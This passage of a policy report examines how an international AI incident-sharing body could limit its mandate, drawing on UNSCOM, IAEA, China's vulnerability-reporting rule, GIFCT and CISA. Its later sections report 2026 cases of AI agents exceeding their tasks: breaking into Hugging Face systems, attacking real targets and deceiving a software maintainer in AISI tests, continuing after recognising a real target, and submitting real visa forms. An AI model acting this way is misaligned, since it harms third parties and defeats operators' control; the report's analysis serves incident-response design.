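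The Clinton administration confirmed the radio monitoring. The hidden antennas are still disputed, though the evidence for them is fairly strong. Gellman cited US government employees and documents, while a White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM against Iraqi concealment.

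Vest and Madsen (1999) claimed that Washington wanted the intelligence for future bombing raids, but this is unproven. They themselves noted that press accounts disagreed on basic facts. The New York Times described a single CIA spy, while Time described several military intelligence operatives.

In a Boston Globe interview quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, said it had "absolutely not" facilitated spying. If Gellman's March report is right, Butler may have believed this, at least about the antennas.

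Restricting the use of UNSCOM's files would not have stopped the technicians, because they collected the transmissions themselves rather than taking them from the files. An AI body would face the same risk from whoever runs its servers. Hersman's proposed fusion centre would add a second risk, because staff on loan from an intelligence service would still work for that service.

Arms Control Today wrote that the early reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The reports did not stop the inspections, since Iraq had ended its cooperation in autumn 1998 and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British bombing, but they made it harder for inspectors to return. When the Security Council created a replacement in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments.

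### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

Iran made a similar charge in June 2025 against the IAEA, whose Statute forbids military use of its assistance. Iranian officials said their agents had brought many secret documents out of Israel. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that sources told the Iranian news agency Fars that someone had secretly passed Iran's confidential communications with the IAEA to Israel.

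The first documents that Iranian media published fall well short of proving that claim. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) reports that they allegedly record contacts between Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, and Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's former representative there. One item is a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016, when Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the Agency. He did not become Director General until December 2019. Ambassadors to the same organisation routinely meet, and a meeting request does not show that anyone handed over inspection data. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) also found no concrete evidence in the documents. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source, but its reading fits the published descriptions.

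Three days before that publication, Grossi had made a similar accusation against Iran. He said it had secretly obtained and analysed confidential Agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The Agency had told its members on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" of this.

After Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of divulging information that had made the strikes possible. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) takes the complaint seriously but rightly treats it as unproven. Israel had its own spies in Iran, and the enrichment plant at Natanz had been public knowledge for more than 20 years, so the strikes are not evidence of a leak. In a statement about the attacks, the IAEA quoted its director general, Rafael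 Grossi, as repeating that "nuclear facilities should never be attacked". This answers the suspicion that he welcomed the strikes but does not settle whether the IAEA leaked any documents.

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the Agency. Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025) reported that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the vote a direct result of Grossi's actions, but his complaint there was about a resolution against Iran that he considered politically motivated. Iran had also just been bombed, so the alleged leak was at most one reason among several.

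The fighting had already interrupted inspections. The Agency had last verified Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent a few days before the first strikes, and the vote made it harder to check what had happened to the uranium since.

Any member looking for a reason to leave could make a similar accusation against an AI body. The body could answer it more easily if it had logged who opened each file. A log cannot show what a reader later told someone, but it can narrow the list of suspects and sometimes show that nobody opened the file.

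### China's 48-hour rule

Unlike a member that chooses to divert information, product vendors in China must by law share software vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The regulations were issued in July 2021 and took effect that September. The Spanish law firm Garrigues notes that vendors must also begin verifying a flaw immediately and alert the upstream supplier if the flaw is in its component.

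The government appears to have enforced the rule early. In late November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. This followed the security field's usual practice. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the government.

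#### How a report reaches the security agencies

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, traced where the reports go next. They worked from regulations, procurement records and the membership lists of the databases involved:

1. A company reports a flaw to MIIT's threat-sharing platform, often before a patch exists.
2. MIIT passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team.
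3. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and distributes the contents to "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to build the information into security products.
4. Those organisations include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

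The legal duty is established, and Cary and Del Rosso make a good documentary case that these organisations have access. They do not show that any of them used a particular report in an attack. They infer such use from the organisations' work, arguing that those with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such material, which is a reasonable expectation of an intelligence service.

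The authors also describe a separate database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself and 151 companies supply. They calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. Companies apply to join this partnership, so the figures do not measure what the 2021 rule collects. The two systems are easy to confuse, and 48 of the 103 companies the authors found on MIIT's lists supply both.

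China's foreign ministry describes the rule as protection against leaks. A ministry spokesperson quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) added that the rule explicitly supports giving vulnerability information directly to a product's makers, including foreign ones. This corrects *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future, which states that the rule prohibits disclosure to foreign entities. A Chinese researcher can still warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but Chinese security agencies may have the same warning before Microsoft has finished the patch.

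#### Evidence of attacks

Most attempts to link the rule to attacks count zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In 2022 Microsoft saw more zero-days from Chinese groups and wrote that the increase "likely" reflected the rule's first full year, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats*. Google's count of zero-days attributed to groups linked with China fell from 12 in 2023 to five in 2024, then rose to at least 10 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

 

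Recorded Future reads the fall after 2023 as a sign that China is probably stockpiling flaws under the rule, while Microsoft took a rise as evidence of the rule's effect. Counting attacks cannot test an explanation that fits both a rise and a fall. The counts also include only detected attacks, and Recorded Future concedes that limited visibility may explain part of the decline.

The strongest evidence predates the 2021 rule. In 2017, Recorded Future's analysts found that the state-security database had delayed publishing critical flaws, probably while hackers used them. A similar test of the rule would compare when MIIT received a report with when the first attack occurred. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because MIIT does not publish the reports and admits only Chinese nationals to the platform.

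The rule's effect on research is also less clear than its critics expected. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found a smaller and less consistent change in the supply of vulnerability reports than its authors had expected. Cary and Del Rosso found a sharper drop in one narrow area, industrial control systems. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but ten in 2022.

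The rule may also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso accept that security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a patch exists. The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* reports that the rule was still in force in November 2026, but China did not respond quickly to the serious flaws in the PHP programming language disclosed that October. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* reports that a week after disclosure, owners had patched over a quarter of the exposed services in the United States and 4 per cent in China. This gap is weak evidence about the rule itself, since a Californian company found the bug and much of China's PHP software is too old to receive a fix.

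The duty applies to companies doing business in China, whatever their nationality, which is its most awkward feature for an AI body. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms that already submit flaws in their own products. Microsoft's 2025 restrictions depend on a participant's home country, so they would not cover a Western company with a Chinese subsidiary. The body would have to ask each applicant which governments can demand information from it, and repeat the question whenever the applicant enters a new market.

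### The counter-terrorism database

An organization's mandate can drift without espionage or legislation. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which large technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist material. When one platform finds an execution video, it can add the video's hash so that other platforms can search for copies without exchanging the video or any user data.

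The database began with images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. GIFCT dates the first expansion to 2019, when it added attackers' livestreams and recordings of their violence. The database still excluded written manifestos. GIFCT (2021) noted that the essay by the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch did not qualify, although extremists circulated it widely as propaganda.

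The forum then added manifestos, branded terrorist publications and certain web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database*. Culliford (2021) reported that the forum would also cover groups such as the Proud Boys and draw on lists from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

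Changing the list matters more than changing the file format. China and Russia can block additions to the Security Council's list, so it contains few groups that any great power wants to protect. Five allied governments can agree much more easily, and some of the groups they name take part in domestic politics.

The forum had a good reason to widen its scope. The old list consisted largely of Islamist organisations, so the database was of little use against white supremacist violence. The forum also acted openly, publishing a 177-page report with the experts' recommendations. The Hill's *Tech coalition expands tracking of extremist content* quotes the report's finding that stakeholders widely considered the scope too narrow. GIFCT (2025) has a section on what the database contains.

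The widening is therefore established, but calling it a failure would be a policy judgement. Outsiders do have one reasonable complaint, which is that researchers cannot check whether a hash belongs in the database, because nobody can turn a hash back into the original video. The same limit protects privacy. The forum relies on its own members to flag mistakes.

Members also decide what to do with a match, and each hash is labeled with the type of content and the group behind it. A platform that objects to a new category can ignore it. An AI body could label its warnings in the same way, so a member who joined to hear about cyber attacks would not have to act on reports about influence operations.

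### The US cyber agency and election misinformation

CISA widened its work with less warning. The US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, so protecting voting machines and voter databases later became part of the agency's job. Because a false message about polling hours can keep people from voting as effectively as a broken machine, officials then had to decide whether protecting an election also meant countering false claims about it.

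During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded reports of suspected misinformation from state and local officials to social media companies, a practice it called "switchboarding". In 2021 it turned a task force on foreign influence into a team that dealt with misinformation generally, including claims by Americans. An official later testified that the agency had stopped switchboarding before the 2022 elections.

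Those facts are established, but whether they amount to censorship is disputed. CISA maintained that it only passed reports on, with a notice that it neither had nor sought the power to remove posts, and that the platforms applied their own rules. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the work censorship. Even with such a notice, a platform may find it hard to treat a message from a security agency as mere information.

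Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued officials from several agencies in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. In July 2023 a federal judge restricted the agencies' contacts with platforms. The appeals court removed CISA from the order that September and put it back in October, which suggests the judges found the question close.

The Supreme Court overturned the order in June 2024 by six votes to three, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Because they wanted to stop future conduct, they had to show that a particular official's contacts with a platform would probably lead it to restrict the plaintiffs' posts. They failed to show this, partly because the platforms had been moderating similar posts under their own policies.

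The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment or whether CISA had exceeded its mandate, so neither side can fairly cite the case as a verdict on switchboarding. The three dissenters did not give one either, because they concentrated on White House pressure over Covid posts.

The dispute damaged work that few people had objected to. In early 2025 the new administration put CISA staff who had worked on misinformation on leave and ended funding for the ISAC that sent cyber warnings to local election offices. The dispute is also behind Senator Paul's resistance to renewing the 2015 Act. An AI body that covered influence operations could likewise lose support for its warnings about hackers because of a dispute over speech.

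### Tsunami warnings from a nuclear-test network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization widened the use of its information without a comparable dispute. It runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The seismic and underwater stations also detect earthquakes, and some of their data can reach a tsunami warning centre faster than data from other sources.

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the organisation's member states agreed in March 2005 to send data to warning centres on a trial basis. They approved a permanent arrangement in November 2006. UNESCO must recognise each centre, and each centre makes its own agreement with the organisation. The first agreement was made in 2008.

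The new use was far from the treaty's main purpose, yet it was not drift. The members made the decision openly, those who supplied the data consented, and separate terms governed the recipients. The other cases meet these conditions to varying degrees:

| Case | Open decision | Consent of suppliers | Separate terms for the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami data | Yes, by member states | Yes | An agreement with each warning centre |
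| Counter-terrorism database | Yes, after a published report | Companies choose what to add and what to act on | New categories and labels in the same database |
| CISA's election work | Partly; much of the detail emerged through litigation | Local officials sent reports voluntarily | No new statute; a notice on messages |
| Eavesdropping through UNSCOM | No | None for the hidden antennas, on Gellman's account | None |

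The tsunami case was also easy because almost nobody loses when a coastal town gets an earlier warning, and earthquake data raises no privacy concerns. Members of the counter-terrorism forum can consent to a new category, but the people whose posts are removed are not members. Members' consent is therefore not enough when the data is about people, although it is enough for data about the sea floor.

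If an AI body founded to deal with cyber attacks wanted to send old account records to police investigating fraud, it could follow the tsunami procedure by holding a recorded vote, asking the developers that supplied the records, and signing an agreement naming the offences covered. It would also need someone outside the membership, such as a court or a data protection authority, to represent the account holders. The member states took almost two years to move from a trial to a permanent arrangement for tsunami data. A trial with an end date would let an AI body act sooner, and its members would have to vote again to continue the new use.

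## Which AI incidents count as security matters: recent cases tested

Members can notice that a body's work is spreading beyond security only if its founders have decided what counts as security. For a bank this is fairly easy, because security mostly means keeping out intruders. AI incidents are harder to classify. Several times in 2026, an AI agent attacked someone's computers although no person wanted it to.

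### Attackers and accidents

The OECD post *When it comes to AI incidents*, which gives its contributors' views rather than the organisation's, sorts incidents by whether an attacker caused them. By that test, it was an accident when a British traffic camera mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and officials fined an uninvolved person. Fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past a facial recognition system, which makes that case a security incident.

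The same weakness can produce either kind of incident. A camera that fails to recognise certain faces as human harms the people who have those faces. If burglars learn to alter their faces so a home security camera ignores them, the weakness becomes a security problem. Its seriousness depends on how easy the trick is and how many people know it.

Whether an incident is classed as a safety or a security matter affects who should hear about it. There is usually little reason to keep an accident secret. Security teams also discuss a weakness openly if attackers already know about it, but if few people do, they prefer to keep it quiet until someone has fixed it. A body that misfiled an incident could therefore reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers or withhold a safety warning from people who needed it. The OECD post recommends extra reporting fields or a parallel process for security cases,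 and a clear way to move an incident from safety to security when an accident reveals something an attacker could use.

American officials draw the line differently. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026) for the standards institute NIST, separates attacks on AI systems, such as stealing models or poisoning training data, from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST is considering a separate part of its incident-response guidance for each category, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

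Security matters should include attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI. Raunak and Cihon classify a state's use of several accounts with an AI provider to run cyber attacks as misuse, a category that also includes models that flatter their users or make things up. A body that handled only attacks on AI would have to turn away a warning about GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025.

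### Three incidents without a hostile person

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the system's actions and told the police about the break-in, but it did not know which AI model the system used.

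The agents came from OpenAI's testing of its own models, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The incident first looked like a crime and turned out to be closer to an accident, the reverse of what the OECD post had in mind. Other platforms needed the same warning in either case.

Hugging Face also had trouble with a purpose test during its own investigation. It first sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. The company then used an open-weight model on its own servers. Staff at a sharing body could call to ask who was making a request, but they too could learn little from the text of an attack about why somebody wants it.

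The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident later that month. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in ten runs an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent deceived the maintainer of a public software project while trying to get malicious code into it, but the maintainer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

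A test based on hostile intent would be hard to apply here. Help Net Security reports that AISI still does not know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access. One recognised that its target was real and carried on, another recognised this but then convinced itself otherwise, and a newer one stopped. Staff would have to read long transcripts and decide what each model had believed, even though the three organisations had suffered much the same kind of intrusion. A test based on what happened to the computers would be more practical.

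In the third incident, an unreleased Anthropic model lost its practice copy of a government form and submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The incident involved no break-in. Anthropic did not name the agency, but Hoefer connects this account with the 20 visa applications sent to the State Department, which did not process any of them.

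Anthropic described the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. The White House, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, called the cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions are defensible, because the form was open to the public and no harm followed, but an agent that looks for the real version when the practice one fails could do more damage on a site that moves money. In another case from the same disclosure, which was closer to hacking, a Claude model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations.

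### Escalation criteria that ignore intent

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, chosen from 27 possible factors, for deciding when an incident should go beyond national authorities and trigger an international response. It excludes intent because responders can rarely establish it early. It also notes that the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

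An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If the evidence is weak, the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, including military uses.
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Any of them leads to escalation, even if nobody has yet suffered harm.
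4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. If there is a match, the assessor adds the harms together.
5. Has the harm in any recognised category reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, the assessor escalates.
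6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread across borders, require international coordination? If so, the assessor escalates.
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that need coordination? Again, the assessor escalates.
8. Was it a near miss or a sign of a serious hazard? If so, the assessor sends an alert, which passes on information or offers help. Otherwise, nothing further happens.

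The immediate triggers address cases where a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but cannot see what the thief does with it. If a rule requires confirmed harm, as California's mostly does, the developer may have nothing to report until it is too late.

The 90-day window would have connected the two July incidents. Agents from different developers went beyond the limits of a test within about two weeks of each other, so an assessor could have treated the incidents as one pattern. The visa forms may also belong to that pattern, but news reports disagree on their date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of the applications in August 2025, eleven months before the July incidents and well outside the window. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026, which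 would be inside it.

Gomez and colleagues note that a single company can usually match only technical causes. Only a central body that receives reports from several developers can recognise the same behaviour in different models. This is one of the better arguments for the proposed body, but it works only if the mandate lets members report incidents that look minor on their own.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They escalated five (including GTG-1002), issued alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case concerned military targeting. They marked it as a test of scope, even though the framework excludes no fields. Ten cases are enough to expose awkward wording but too few to show how often assessors would agree, and the researchers accept that others might have judged some cases differently.

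Severity criteria like these are designed to pick out incidents that need international attention, including some that have little to do with security. Founders who want a security-only body therefore also need a purpose test.

### Six cases and three tests

The July break-in, the AISI runs and the visa forms all involve agents that went beyond their tasks. Three other kinds of case are harder to place:

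- **Distillation**, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's.
- **AI-made sexual images.** Gomez and colleagues describe how thousands of unconnected users of xAI's Grok created sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour.
- **A dangerous capability found before release.** Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons.

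The founders could choose among at least three purpose tests. The simplest is a closed list of hazards. The list used here combines the three immediate triggers from Gomez and colleagues with offensive hacking, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as a systemic risk. It leaves out harmful manipulation, another systemic risk in the code, because including it would soon have staff judging political speech.

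Under an attack test, staff would accept a warning if sharing it would help protect computer systems, or the information on them, from attack. This test is close to the definition of "cybersecurity purpose" in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

The last option is a weighing test, modelled on INTERPOL's predominance test. Staff would accept a warning unless its commercial, political or other non-security element outweighed its security element.

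The results below are this report's own illustration. No organisation has applied these tests to these cases, and readers could reasonably dispute several entries.

| Case | Closed list | Attack test | Weighing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | In: offensive hacking | In: other platforms can protect themselves | In: security clearly dominates |
| AISI test runs | In: attempted hacking of real targets | In: software projects can watch for similar attempts | In: security clearly dominates |
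| Visa forms | Out: no hacking, and no sign that Anthropic could not stop the model | Probably out: the site accepted the forms normally | In, narrowly: a small security element with little against it |
| Distillation | Out: the weights never left the owner's servers | Partly in: methods of detection, but not the complaint | Depends on the copy's safeguards and what the warning contains |
| AI-made sexual images | Out: not on the list | Out, except for any way around a safeguard | Out: mainly a crime against the people shown |
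| Biological-weapons capability found before release | Unclear: a tester got the help, but no attacker did | Out: it endangers people, not computers | In, without details of the model's commercial progress |

The tests give the same result for the two cases that caused the most alarm, and no test requires staff to identify a hostile person. If the founders added "malicious" to the attack test, staff might have to exclude the Hugging Face break-in once they learned where the agents came from.

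The tests give different results for the visa forms because the weighing test works only when there is something to set against the security element. INTERPOL can weigh a bribery charge against the accused man's politics. When an agent fills in the wrong form, there is no political element, and the warning gives its sender no commercial advantage, so even a slight security element is enough to admit the report. Over time, this would let many trivial reports into the body. Staff applying the closed list or the attack test would exclude the forms, but they would also lose an early sign of how agents behave when a task is blocked. The founders could avoid both problems by explicitly admitting near misses. The National Law Review explains that the American agencies' definition of a control incident covers an operator's implicit limits as well as its explicit ones. A model that was supposed to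 use a practice form was under such an implicit limit.

The disagreement over the biological capability is more serious, because the attack test would exclude one of the most dangerous things a developer could discover. A closed list can include it if the wording is right. The trigger in Gomez and colleagues concerns help that somebody has already provided, whereas a laboratory that tests a model before release has found an ability that nobody has misused. A list that named "the ability to provide" such help would cover that discovery. The founders would then have to decide how much detail the developer should send, since competitors would see it too.

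All three tests exclude the sexual images, although Gomez and colleagues escalated that case because of the combined harm. These judgments are compatible because the images severely harmed the people in them, but a hospital or a rival developer could not use a warning about them to defend a network. Police and media regulators are better placed to act, and platforms can exchange digital fingerprints of known images, much as the counter-terrorism forum does. If users had found a way around Grok's safeguards, the body could reasonably share that method so other developers could block it. The body should not judge which images are acceptable, because doing so could draw it into the kind of dispute over speech that damaged CISA.

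### Distillation as theft, danger and competition

To distil another company's model, a developer sends it a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Each question may look like an ordinary customer's. Developers also distil their own large models to make cheaper versions, so distillation is not itself a sign of wrongdoing.

Security specialists disagree about how to classify model extraction, which means rebuilding a model from its answers. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, lists it with data poisoning as an intentional incident. Raunak and Cihon count model theft as an attack on AI, but they mention distillation separately, under misuse, and only where someone uses it to make a version without safeguards. Under their scheme, a company that copied a model through distillation and kept the safeguards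 would not obviously have caused an incident.

It helps to judge commercial injury and danger separately, because either can occur without the other. Suppose one firm trains a model on Claude's answers, adds good safeguards and sells it at half the price. Anthropic has lost money, perhaps unfairly, but nobody is in more danger than before. Suppose a second firm trains on the same answers, removes the model's refusals to discuss dangerous pathogens and publishes the weights. It may take no customers from Anthropic, but the body's members would want to know about it at once.

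The body could therefore ask for evidence of how the copy behaves rather than how it was made. An independent laboratory could put the same dangerous questions to both models and compare the answers. If the copy refused as reliably as the original, staff would reject the complaint as a commercial matter. If it gave expert-level help, they would accept the warning without having to decide whether a theft had taken place, because a model that helps people make weapons is just as dangerous if its developer trained it honestly.

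This approach works only if the laboratory can reach the suspected copy. If a firm kept its copy private for use by its own government's hackers, the laboratory could not compare the two models, and the accusing developer might have no evidence except suspicious accounts. Gomez and colleagues treat the transfer of a harmful ability from one model to another, through stolen weights or imitation, as a way that an incident spreads. On that view, staff would have some reason to accept a warning about large-scale copying before anyone had examined the copy if tests had already shown that the original model could do serious damage with its safeguards removed, but no reason if the original lacked such abilities.

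The rest of the complaint needs more caution. A developer that detects copying will know the pattern of questions, the accounts involved and perhaps the name of the firm behind them. Other developers can use the pattern to search their own logs, which is a security reason to share it. But the pattern also shows them how the first developer detects copying, which would help any member that wanted to distil its competitors' models without getting caught. The body could reduce that risk by having its own staff receive the pattern and compare it with members' logs, so that members never exchange it directly.

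The firm's name is the most sensitive part. If five developers closed a company's accounts because a sixth had accused it, the company could complain that its competitors had organised a boycott. Each developer can decide from evidence in its own logs, so it seldom needs the name. A government that suspects spying may need the name, but the accuser can give it to that government directly. Members may still guess a withheld name, because so few firms train models of this kind.

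An accuser also has an obvious interest in describing its commercial complaint as a security threat. The accusation may still be true, but someone without a competing model should check it. If a closed list covered only stolen weights, staff would avoid this work, but they would also miss the second firm and its unguarded model. On balance, the weighing test handles distillation best, provided that staff weigh each part of the warning separately rather than accept or reject the whole file.

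### National security only, or near misses too

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a deliberately narrow regime that would cover only extreme threats, those that could kill thousands of people within months. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose such a threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions.

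An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Ortega's subject is narrow, but near misses within it would count as full incidents. For example, if a skilled amateur used the model to find a serious flaw in a target's system, and the target happened to fix it the day before the attack, the developer would still have to report the event because it cast doubt on the claim about amateurs.

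The regime is also limited to models that developers have released to the public, which may exclude more than Ortega wanted. It would probably not cover the visa forms, a break-in by a model under test like the one at Hugging Face, or a biological capability that a developer found before release. The developer would still have to address that capability in its national security case. This limit was easier to defend in March 2025, when Ortega was writing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for models they use internally, and the incidents of 2026 are a good reason to require them to do so.

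Developers would also write the claims they would later be judged against, so a company that promised little would have few incidents to report. An AI body could correct for this by writing standard claims for all its members. The rest of the proposal would be harder to adopt, because Ortega's agency could demand access to a model and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Companies would therefore be reporting to a regulator, which encourages caution.

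So far, the number of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions does not support the usual argument against a broader scope, that minor reports would bury the important ones. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, or fewer than two a week. About half of them reached an outside party. The executive's estimate of more than 80 cases would mean about five a week, which a small staff could read in full. Mitiga sells protection against incidents, so it has some interest in a high count, but even the higher figure fits the argument for including near misses. The number will grow as companies use more agents, and a duty to report would reveal cases that they now keep to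 themselves.

Misuse by ordinary users can produce more cases than a shared body's staff could read. At 6,700 sexual images an hour, one product could produce 26,800 cases in four hours, and sexual images are only one kind of misuse. A body that collected every near miss in every subject would have to rely on developers' summaries, which would lack the detail that makes an incident report useful.

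These figures support a mandate that covers a narrow range of subjects but includes near misses. The Gomez and colleagues framework could keep this manageable, since a near miss leads to an alert and not to full escalation. The visa forms case would then take up a few paragraphs in a weekly bulletin. If three other developers recognised the same behaviour in their own agents, staff could link the reports and reassess how serious it was.

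## Enforcing use restrictions on AI information

After the body sends out a warning, its staff can check who opened the file on the body's own servers and may notice if the text appears somewhere it shouldn't, but they can't see what a member's engineers remember from it or say in later planning meetings. Founders can therefore do more by controlling what the body shares than by policing how it is used afterwards.

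### Dual-use information

A recipient cannot unlearn dual-use information such as a jailbreak, so an order to delete the file achieves little.

The simplest remedy is data minimisation, which means removing every detail that a recipient does not need. For example, staff would remove the cover story from a hospital's copy of the GTG-1002 warning, because the hospital needs only the attackers' server addresses. But a developer training a safeguard against the cover story needs its actual wording, and minimisation does not stop that developer from misusing it.

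Some members can get the answer they need without receiving the body's files. Suppose the body holds 200 server addresses that an attacker used, and a developer wants to know whether any of its millions of customers connected from them. With a technique called private set intersection, the two sides' computers exchange encrypted values and find the addresses that appear on both lists, without revealing the rest of either list to the other side. Exchanging ordinary digital fingerprints, as the counter-terrorism forum does for videos, would not give the same protection. The internet's older numbering system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can fingerprint them all and look up which address matches each fingerprint.

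Private queries work best for exact matches, such as addresses and malware files, and are much less useful for finding a pattern of innocent-looking requests. A member could also submit a long list of guesses to find out what the body knows, so staff would have to cap the number of queries.

The staff could test a jailbreak on members' models and tell each developer only whether it worked. Developers whose models resisted the jailbreak would never need its text, but the others would need it to fix the weakness.

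Delayed release gives defenders a head start. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a US government coordinator receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it privately to agencies and companies that can respond, before the public learns of it. The proposal adapts a practice from software security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and usually publishes after a patch exists. In one of the paper's examples, a developer discovers a hacking ability in an unreleased model, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

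A delay in disclosing a software flaw can end when the manufacturer releases a patch. Delays for AI weaknesses often have no such end point because, as Wei and Heim point out, AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix within a model. Even with a good filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Staff would have to judge when to release the information, and a developer with poor safeguards would keep asking for more time. A fixed limit, with a recorded reason for any extension, would make those requests easier to refuse.

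### Agencies with several jobs

The same government may defend hospitals' networks, regulate AI developers and spy on foreign computers, sometimes through one agency. The National Security Agency, for example, handles both defence and espionage. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the state's new AI office will enforce the AI safety law, write rules and charge developers the fees that fund the office. It will also receive the developers' incident reports.

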